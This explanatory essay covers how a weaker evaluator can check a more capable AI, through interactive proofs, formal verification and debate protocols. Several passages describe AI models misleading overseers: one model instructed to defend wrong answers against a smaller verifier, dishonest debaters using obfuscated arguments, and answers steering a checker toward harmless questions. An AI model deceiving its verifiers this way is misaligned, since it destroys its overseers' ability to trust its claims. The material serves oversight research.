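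Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, even though a novice who can't judge answers in the field might seem unable to tell which past answers were right. He replies that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

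Success is especially informative when there were many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. Once the novice has verified a few experts, they can give some credence to the people those experts trained or recommend. But a juror usually cannot look up witnesses' track records, and Goldman's overall verdict is mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether such methods reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified judgement.

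### Trusting a successor

An agent that designs a more capable successor, or improves its own program, faces the same problem before there is any track record. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent can't work out what the successor would do in every situation, because then the successor would be no smarter than the agent. The agent has to reason about the successor's decisions in general terms, which they call Vingean reflection. For example, it might try to prove that every action the successor takes will be safe, without knowing what those actions are.

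The theory of tiling agents studies when an agent would approve a successor that shares its important properties, so that these repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. Early work used agents that rely on formal proof. Suppose a parent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, and reasons:

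1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish the first step by examining the successor's program. The second step is a problem, even though the parent already relies on T for its own decisions. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T can already prove the statement S.

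Let S be "pressing this button is safe". If the parent could prove the second step in T, then T would prove that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T would prove S, whatever the button did. The same would hold for every other action, so the parent's safety proofs would be worthless. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

A successor that reasons in a stronger system doesn't avoid the obstacle. The stronger system proves everything that T proves, so if the parent could prove that the stronger system's safety proofs are reliable, the second step would follow for T as well. The parent may be able to prove this about a weaker system, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than the last. The parent could also require a safety proof for each action and check the proof itself. This requires no trust in the successor, but the successor could then do only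 what the parent had time to approve.

Practical agents will rely on probabilities more than on formal proof, and sources differ on how much this helps. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It sketches some first positive results for agents that choose what they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

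The simplest result from Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan for every possible observation at once. If the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks, the agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself, because some plan without modifications produces the same behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has settled all its later choices in advance, so it never has to trust a decision it can't predict.

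They therefore also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and it may do so both times. An agent with this weakness would have a reason to modify itself.

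Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent has no such reason if they assume that these coordination failures never arise. They say the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They go on to look for weaker assumptions that would make the agent reason more realistically about its later decisions.

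## Checking a claim without a model of its source

A parent agent that checks a safety proof for each of its successor's actions doesn't have to trust the successor, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. An evaluator can treat any source this way if it accepts only claims it can check. But a much more capable source will often make claims that take the evaluator too long to check in full. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have found ways to check some of these claims with a few random questions.

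### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, a source called the prover makes a claim and exchanges messages with a bounded evaluator called the verifier, which then accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier can flip coins to choose its questions. In the definition that Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, use, the protocol has to provide two guarantees:

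- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, any prover has only a small chance of getting the verifier to accept it.

Soundness holds for every possible prover, so the verifier needs no hypothesis about the one it faces. Unlike the coin predictor, it doesn't have to assign probabilities to its source's outputs. It needs only the probabilities of its own coin flips, which are known. The prover may have access to the verifier's program, as Putnam's machine has access to the predictor's, as long as the prover can't predict the coin flips.

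The guarantee applies to one claim at a time. A verifier that accepts a claim learns nothing about why the prover made it or whether its next claim will be true.

### Freivalds' check

A good example is a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A and B are square tables of numbers, or matrices, with n rows and n columns, and the source claims that their product is C. The verifier:

1. flips n coins to get a list t of zeros and ones;
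2. multiplies B by t, then multiplies A by the result;
3. multiplies C by t;
4. rejects the claim if the two results differ.

A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row j and column k. The verifier misses the error only if every number in Dt is zero. Changing the kth coin flip from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the jth number in Dt by that nonzero entry. The jth number can therefore be zero for at most one value of the kth flip, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

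For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), the product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the source gives the second row as (11, 11). With t = (1, 0), the verifier gets (4, 10) from A and B but (4, 11) from C, and rejects. With t = (1, 1), it gets (10, 22) both ways and misses the error. It also misses the error with (0, 0) but catches it with (0, 1), so this false product passes half the time. A source that knew the verifier would use (1, 1) could always pass by keeping each row's sum correct, so the coin flips have to be fresh.

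A false product has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds, each with new coin flips. Each round takes about 6n² additions and multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 2n³. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 120 million operations, and multiplying takes 2 billion. For matrices with 20 rows, the 20 rounds take three times as many operations as multiplying, so the check is only worthwhile for larger matrices. There are faster ways to multiply very large matrices, and a machine-checked proof that OpenAI published in 2026 lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 9/4, which is still above the check's exponent of 2.

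A false product has a one in a million chance of passing, which is different from the chance that a product that passed is false. If a source submits a million products and only one is correct, the verifier should expect to accept the correct one and about one false one. A verifier that lets a source keep revising and resubmitting therefore needs more rounds.

### Why spot checks can miss an error

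Checking a few random parts of a claim is usually less effective than Freivalds' check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. A schedule with ten sessions must meet 100 requirements. Each session must fit its speakers' and room's availability, and each of the 45 pairs must avoid both a room clash and a speaker clash. The organiser picks a requirement at random and compares the times with the records.

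If the schedule violates one of the 100 requirements, each draw has a 1% chance of finding the violation. The chance of missing it after n draws is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at 299 draws. Checking every requirement once would take far less work and settle the question. Even without repeats, the organiser needs 95 checks for a 95% chance of finding the violation.

Spot checks work much better when errors are common. If the schedule violated ten requirements, 29 draws would be enough. Freivalds' check works well even when only one entry in a million is wrong, because each number in Ct combines all the entries in a row. At least half of the possible lists t expose the error, so the verifier needs to try only a few lists.

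### Spreading an error

Interactive proofs for harder claims use polynomials to get the same effect. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and in general two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the prover sends a false polynomial, its value at a random point from a large range will almost always differ from the true polynomial's.

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed around 1990, uses this to verify a sum with too many terms to add up. As a small example, let g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 1, with all arithmetic done modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Adding the values of g when x and y are each 0 or 1 gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 9, but the prover claims that the sum is 10.

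1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true answer is 5x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To match its claim, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 6x + 2.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 44, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 44. The true value is 37.
3. The verifier asks for g(7, y) as a formula in y. The true answer is 7y + 15. The prover sends 14y + 15, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 44.
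4. The verifier picks a random y, say 10, and calculates g(7, 10) = 85 itself. The prover's formula gives 155, or 54 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects.

The verifier accepts the false claim only if one of its random numbers is a point where a false line crosses the true one. The probability of this is at most 1/101 in each round and at most 2/101 in total.

The verifier could easily have added four terms itself. With 100 variables there are 2^100 terms, but the protocol still takes only 100 rounds and one calculation of g. Suppose the source claims that no acceptable schedule exists for a conference with 100 yes-or-no choices. The source could prove that an acceptable schedule exists by showing one, but nobody could list what is wrong with each of 2^100 unacceptable schedules. The verifier can instead write the requirements as a polynomial that equals 1 for an acceptable schedule and 0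 for any other. Its sum over all schedules is the number of acceptable ones, which the source claims is zero. If the polynomial has degree at most 300 in each variable and the arithmetic is modulo the prime 2^127 − 1, the verifier has less than a 1 in 10^33 chance of accepting a false claim.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no problems that have interactive proofs with an efficient verifier. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether White can force a win within a limited number of moves in a version of chess played on boards of any size. A powerful enough prover could therefore convince a laptop of the answer. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara et al., 2024)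 cites the theorem as evidence of how much a verifier can gain from interacting with a prover.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

These protocols assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, because their verifier is a person questioning an AI model. They set one target for the probability of accepting a false claim and another for the probability of failing to accept a true claim from an honest model. Three numbers describe each check:

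- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A check that the person gets wrong might pass anything, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If these numbers are the same for every check and the person accepts only after n passes, then

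probability of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))^n

probability of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)^n

Both bounds fall as n grows, because each extra check can catch a false claim but can also fail a true one by mistake. The first target therefore sets a minimum number of checks and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the bounds can't guarantee both targets for any number of checks.

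Zhang and colleagues apply this to Freivalds' check on matrices with 20 rows. They aim for at most a 5% chance of accepting a false product and at most a 10% chance of failing to accept a true one, and they assume that a and c are both about 0.99. With four rounds, a false product could pass 6.5% of the time. Five rounds reduce this to 3.3% and still accept at least 91.1% of true products. With six, the guarantee for true products falls below 90%, so five is the only number of rounds that meets both targets.

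Multiplying the matrices directly would settle the claim if the person made no mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues assume the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time. A false product could then pass 6.2% of the time, which is too often to meet the target. The comparison depends on how hard they assume the multiplication is. If they assigned it half the mental load, direct multiplication would meet both targets too.

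The schedule fares much worse. If the organiser carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, the number of draws rises from 299 to 332, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule falls below 1 in 10^15. If the organiser also uses four rounds in five to follow up suspicions from the conversation, the number rises to 1,663. Follow-up questions may be useful, but they don't count as evidence because nobody knows how likely they are to expose an error. The model's answers might also steer the organiser towards harmless questions.

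The number c is the hardest to justify because it has to hold against every possible prover, including one that gives accurate answers but arranges them to confuse. An average success rate from a study of ordinary reviewers wouldn't show that it does. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably.

The simulations use AI models on both sides. One model answers a question and gives supporting claims, and a second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part. The first model may then revise its answer. The table shows how often the second model accepted right and wrong initial answers without revision. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder. The last column gives the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted, the factor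 by which acceptance should multiply the odds that an answer is right.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% | × 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% | × 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% | × 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% | × 0.8 |
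| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% | × 2.0 |

Haiku's acceptance of an answer was good evidence on the easier questions but worthless on the harder ones, possibly because Haiku challenged only the claims it partly understood. On the harder questions, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though that difference could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false answers, or 18 when Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model, though this difference could again be due to chance. These results cover only two instructions, whereas soundness has to hold for every possible strategy. The verifying models also chose their own challenges, with no known error bounds, so the experiments don't test the theorems. They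 do show that a verifier's acceptance of a claim after a conversation can be very weak evidence that the claim is true.

### A predictor that is nearly the best in its class

A source may offer the evaluator a predictor instead of a single claim. In probably approximately correct (PAC) verification, a verifier with little data checks whether a predictor is nearly the best in a stated class. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced the idea in 2021.

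The verifier can easily estimate how often a predictor is wrong by trying it on random examples with known answers. With 1,000 examples, the estimate is usually within three percentage points. It is much harder to check that no other member of the class would do better. If opt is the lowest error rate in the class, the verifier should end up, with high probability, with a predictor whose error rate is at most

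α × opt + ε

where ε is a small margin and α is 1 in the best case. A dishonest prover should have little chance of getting it to accept a predictor that is much worse than this.

Gur and colleagues show how this can work for parity rules. A parity rule picks some positions in a string of zeros and ones and bases its prediction on whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. For strings of length 100 there are 2^100 such rules, far too many to try. But the verifier can estimate how well the best rule predicts without finding out which rule it is. The prover then names a rule, and the verifier tests whether its accuracy matches the estimate. In their final protocol, the number of random examples the verifier needs doesn't depend on the length of the strings.

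They prove a similar result for predictors that use only k of the available inputs. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 166 million ways to choose three. The number of examples the verifier needs grows in proportion to 2^k but does not depend on the total number of inputs. Both results assume that every combination of input values is equally likely.

If the honest prover can have unlimited computing power, a fixed number of labelled examples is enough for any class, so Gur and colleagues consider that version trivial. They focus on "doubly efficient" protocols, in which the honest prover must also run in a reasonable time.

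PAC verification doesn't assume that the class contains the truth, so the best hypothesis in the class can be far from true. An honest prover could convince the coin predictor that 1/2 is the best fixed bias for the alternating machine, and the predictor still couldn't predict the next flip. The factor α can weaken the guarantee further. For one class of shallow circuits that Gur and colleagues study, α grows with the length of the input. If α were 50 and the best circuit were wrong on 1% of inputs, the guarantee would allow an error rate of 50%, which is no better than guessing. The verifier can detect a high error rate by measuring it, but that won't give it a better class.

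### Claims that remain out of reach

A verifier can check a claim only if it can state the claim in its own terms. The tenth-century observer of the air conditioner couldn't check a claim about compressed gases. The claim must also be definitely true or false, so Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements, creative work and questions about what somebody prefers.

The verifier also needs to know how likely each check is to miss a false claim. This is difficult when the claim depends on something other than calculation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. Computer scientists call such a source an oracle. Chiesa and colleagues cite a proof that checking a computation that uses an oracle can't always be made much faster than repeating it. Laboratory results generally don't follow a formula that would make one false result affect many others, so the verifier has to rely on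 spot checks.

Several methods get round this, each with an extra assumption. A protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi relies on the conclusion staying the same if a small share of oracle answers are wrong. A source would then have to falsify many results to support a false conclusion, and repeating a few of them would probably expose it. Debate relies on an honest opponent. Chiesa and colleagues have the laboratory digitally sign each result, and anyone can check the signature without repeating the test. The verifier still needs no model of the source, but it has to trust the laboratory.

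Chiesa and colleagues mainly study whether a source can prove a claim while keeping its data secret. An interactive proof is zero knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Suppose a company says it has a molecule that passes every test in a list, but won't reveal the molecule's structure. Imagine a table with a row for each possible molecule, a column for each test and a random result in each cell, so no row gives information about another. A dishonest company could pick a row at random and behave exactly as if all its results were passes. Only that row would reveal the lie, so a verifier that can catch it has to look up results there. But when the company is honest, the verifier looks up the real molecule's row in the same way, and so learns which molecule it is. Zero-knowledge verification is therefore impossible in general, even if the verifier has plenty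 of time. If the results are signed, however, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds valid signatures, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Checking a true claim also requires a prover that is able and willing to prove it. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, but it couldn't have proved that its opening move was the best. In the sum-check example with 100 choices, an honest prover might have to add 2^100 terms, which no existing computer can do. A source may also have a proof but decline to give it. If a claim fails a review, or the source refuses to take part, the verifier has learned only that nobody has proved the claim, not that it is false.

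Problems outside PSPACE have no such protocol, however capable the prover, because every problem that has an interactive proof is in PSPACE. One example is whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can answer this correctly for every program. A source may be able to prove that a particular program runs forever, but no protocol with a single prover works for every program that runs forever.

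### Proofs too long for a person to read

A mathematical claim can be checked more simply. The source writes out a complete formal proof, and a program called a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean or Rocq, checks every step. Unless the program has a bug, a false theorem cannot pass. The proof can be enormous, but the evaluator has to understand only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

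Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the AI model Claude wrote a Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take five months. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that it relies only on the axioms of mathematics. Checking the proof doesn't require knowing how Claude found it or whether Claude is usually reliable.

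Formal proofs can also establish properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on an October project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes.

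Fuzzing is a form of spot checking and has the same weakness as the organiser's random draws. A program that accepts inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, and a bug may affect only a few of them. Claude and its human partners turned the existing tests into formal statements about every input up to that size. While trying to prove these statements, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

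EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. The proofs cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and use a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. They don't establish that the software is correct, because a program that did nothing would also meet this standard. To prove that software does what it should, someone must first specify what that is. Claude has proved this in one case, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard.

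### Proving the wrong statement

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem that looks familiar may mean something different. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is phrased, and that checking the phrasing often takes a human expert. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing the right statement has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

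Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake of this kind, in which an error in the unproved material that the proof relied on made a theorem weaker than the published claim. Claude had also proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. The proof checker would have accepted either, so the team found most such problems only after building a tool for reviewing the statements.

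Even a correct statement may not answer the question people care about. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers, with proofs in Lean, on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The most prominent result is a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that the formal proofs don't establish every claim in the papers, and links to a file on "departures" in Anthropic's own collection.

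In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, addressed whether the encryption people use is still safe. The theorem describes how the attack's running time grows as one measure of the lattice's size increases. The US standards fix that measure at 256 and gain security in another way. Even against the smallest version of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is much worse than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve, but no proof in the collection shows by how much.

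OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is similar. The hypothesis was that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is too many for any computer to store.

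Some attacks need no formal statement because anyone can run them and see whether they work. Cryptography Engineering contrasts the subtler results with one such attack, on a weakened version of the HAWK signature scheme. The code runs in a few hours, and anyone who doubts the attack can check whether it recovers the secret keys.

The lattice papers also came with a claim that nobody can check in either way. Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The panel regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. But the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the model searched and how good it is at finding attacks, so here the evaluator needs a view of the source. The panel therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems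 withstood attack and how much effort they devoted to each.

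## Judging between two opposing sources

A bounded verifier can check a very long calculation by a single source, provided it can write down exactly what counts as correct. Many claims depend on human judgement at some point, for example on whether a medical study has a serious flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second source that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. In their protocol:

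1. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the debate and picks as winner the one who said the most useful true thing.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The full case for a destination is a tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies. A debate follows only one path through that tree, so the judge never hears about beaches, prices or Hawaii. If both debaters choose their statements well, the end of the path shows which side the whole tree supports. Similarly, a novice at Go can't judge two experts' moves but can count the score at the end.

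A single false statement is enough to lose the debate, because the opponent needs to refute only one. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose points for leaving an argument unanswered, so a dishonest speaker can gain by making more claims than the opponent has time to refute. Both debaters may also give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true for a particular judge and subject is an empirical question.

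### Counting primes by halves

A small version of another of their examples shows how the debaters can shrink a large claim. Alice says there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, but there are six. The judge can add and test whether one small number is prime. In each round, Alice splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

1. Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The second count should be two, so Bob picks it.
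2. She says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks the second half, which has only one.
3. She says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob picks the second half, which has none.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob picks 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and decides for Bob. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but she couldn't remove it, because two correct counts can't add up to a false total. If her total had been right, she could have given correct counts in every round, and Bob would have had no error to expose. Doubling the range adds only one round, so settling a dispute over the number of primes up to 2^100 would take 100 rounds.

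In the sum-check protocol, random numbers expose a false total. Here Bob has to expose it, so he has to know which of Alice's two counts is wrong.

### What longer debates can settle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how longer debates let a judge decide harder questions. They model the judge as a polynomial-time program H and assume that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

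| Statements before the verdict | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P, which the judge can solve alone | Does this conference schedule have a conflict? |
| One, by Alice | NP, whose answers the judge can check | Is there a schedule without conflicts? |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | Σ₂P | Is there a schedule that works whichever speakers arrive late? |
| Any polynomial number | PSPACE | Can White force a win within a limited number of moves? |

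With two statements, Alice wins if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge's verdict H(question, x, y) favours her. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", and the problems that such alternating formulas can express are exactly those in PSPACE. For easier problems, the judge can be even weaker. Gezer (2026) proves in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* that a judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can settle any problem in P with an arbitrarily small chance of error.

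A second debater is useful when a calculation relies on a black box, such as human judgement, that the verifier can query but not inspect. A single prover can also convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this result fails for such calculations. Debate still works, because the argument by halves doesn't depend on how the judge settles the last step, whether by testing a number for primality or by asking a doctor if a study is sound.

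### Reading 23 bits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. Their main example is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice says the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob says it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
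2. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice's own value for it is 1.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate and Alice's values for its output and two inputs, and checks them.

If the true output is 1, Bob can always find such a gate, because a circuit with no faulty gate would give the true output. Naming one of s gates takes log₂(s) bits and the values take three more, so the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates. This is close to the minimum, because the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on all n input bits. The paper also proves that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

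The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and see the entire input, that everyone knows the circuit, and that the judge makes no mistakes. It doesn't count the million values Alice writes, Bob's search through them, or the judge's work in looking up which wires lead to the disputed gate. The assumption about computing power hardly matters for a million gates, because a laptop could do either debater's work, but it does matter for the hardest problems in PSPACE. How much a judge must read when the debaters are limited is an open question.

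### Errors that neither debater can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters in 2020 and found that the dishonest side could often exploit this. In *Debate update*, they call it the obfuscated-arguments problem.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. To pick a false one every time, he would have to factor the number, and no efficient way to do that on ordinary computers is known. If he guesses each time the range is halved, his chance of reaching a factor after about a thousand halvings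 is roughly 1 in 10^300.

Bob can argue his own case by presenting the fast test and a proof that it works. But Alice can then respond as he did to her case, by saying there must be a mistake that she can't find. The judge sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who claims it contains a hidden error. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in Alice's.

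Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long. Bob could explain that factors are hard to find but a mistake in a short proof isn't, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano couldn't identify a similar difference for the physics questions in their debates, which were about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could start with a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. They could then defend that claim with another of the same kind, and so on, until they had many false but plausible claims to build on.

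A judge can't identify dishonest arguments by length alone, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments as trees, and less than half of each tree already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. If errors are independent, a judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 steps should be only 37% sure that all of them are right.

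This puts the table's last two rows largely out of reach. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. A fast checker with access to random numbers can verify a written proof of these claims, so MA is close to NP.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed the first response, doubly-efficient debate, in a 2023 paper. Alice has to write out every step of her argument, Bob names a step, and the judge checks it. An honest debater on either side then has to do little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice's case for RSA-2048 fails because it would need a line for each of about 2^1024 possible factors.

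Debates that involve chance events need an extra rule. If Alice simulates 20 coin flips and reports 20 heads, each flip is plausible, so Bob cannot point to a false step. To prevent this, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. If either number is random, so is the outcome.

People's verdicts also vary. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review excludes badly designed studies, so for each study Alice predicts the share of human raters who would find a clear flaw, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, a sample of raters decides whether her prediction was close enough.

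This works only if small errors in the predictions don't add up to a large one. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K × ε for some modest number K. The number of verdicts the judge needs grows with K², so the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. In an argument with 10,000 steps, K has to be well below 100.

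The method also requires that Alice can write the argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's reasoning may be short in its own terms but impossibly long in steps that people can judge. In that case, an honest Alice cannot present a true claim.

### Estimating instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into parts but changes Bob's task. He now gives each part a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false part. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong that probability was.

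For example, Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and each part a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, for which his estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she splits that part into ten, his estimate for each new part is off by about one point. She therefore gains very little from an error that neither of them can find.

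The drawback is that some true arguments lose. Suppose that all ten parts are true and the claim needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can still say that exactly one part is false, with a 10% chance for each. His estimate for the claim is completely wrong, but his estimate for each part is off by only 10 points, so Alice has little to expose. The protocol therefore requires stability: if each part's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a small number. In this example, ρ is 10. If Alice can't find a stable way to split her claim, the protocol may reject it even if it is true, though a false claim still loses, at least on average.

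The guarantee against false claims has three weaknesses. First, it covers the average over many questions, so the wrong side may win on a particular one. Second, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for claims with q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. Third, the proof shows that good estimates exist, but it constructs them with a procedure that uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the estimates in some other way. The main theorem in the paper's first version also had an error, which came from the definition of stability and has since been corrected.

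### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same stable arguments with a simpler rule. In its example, Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some assumption.

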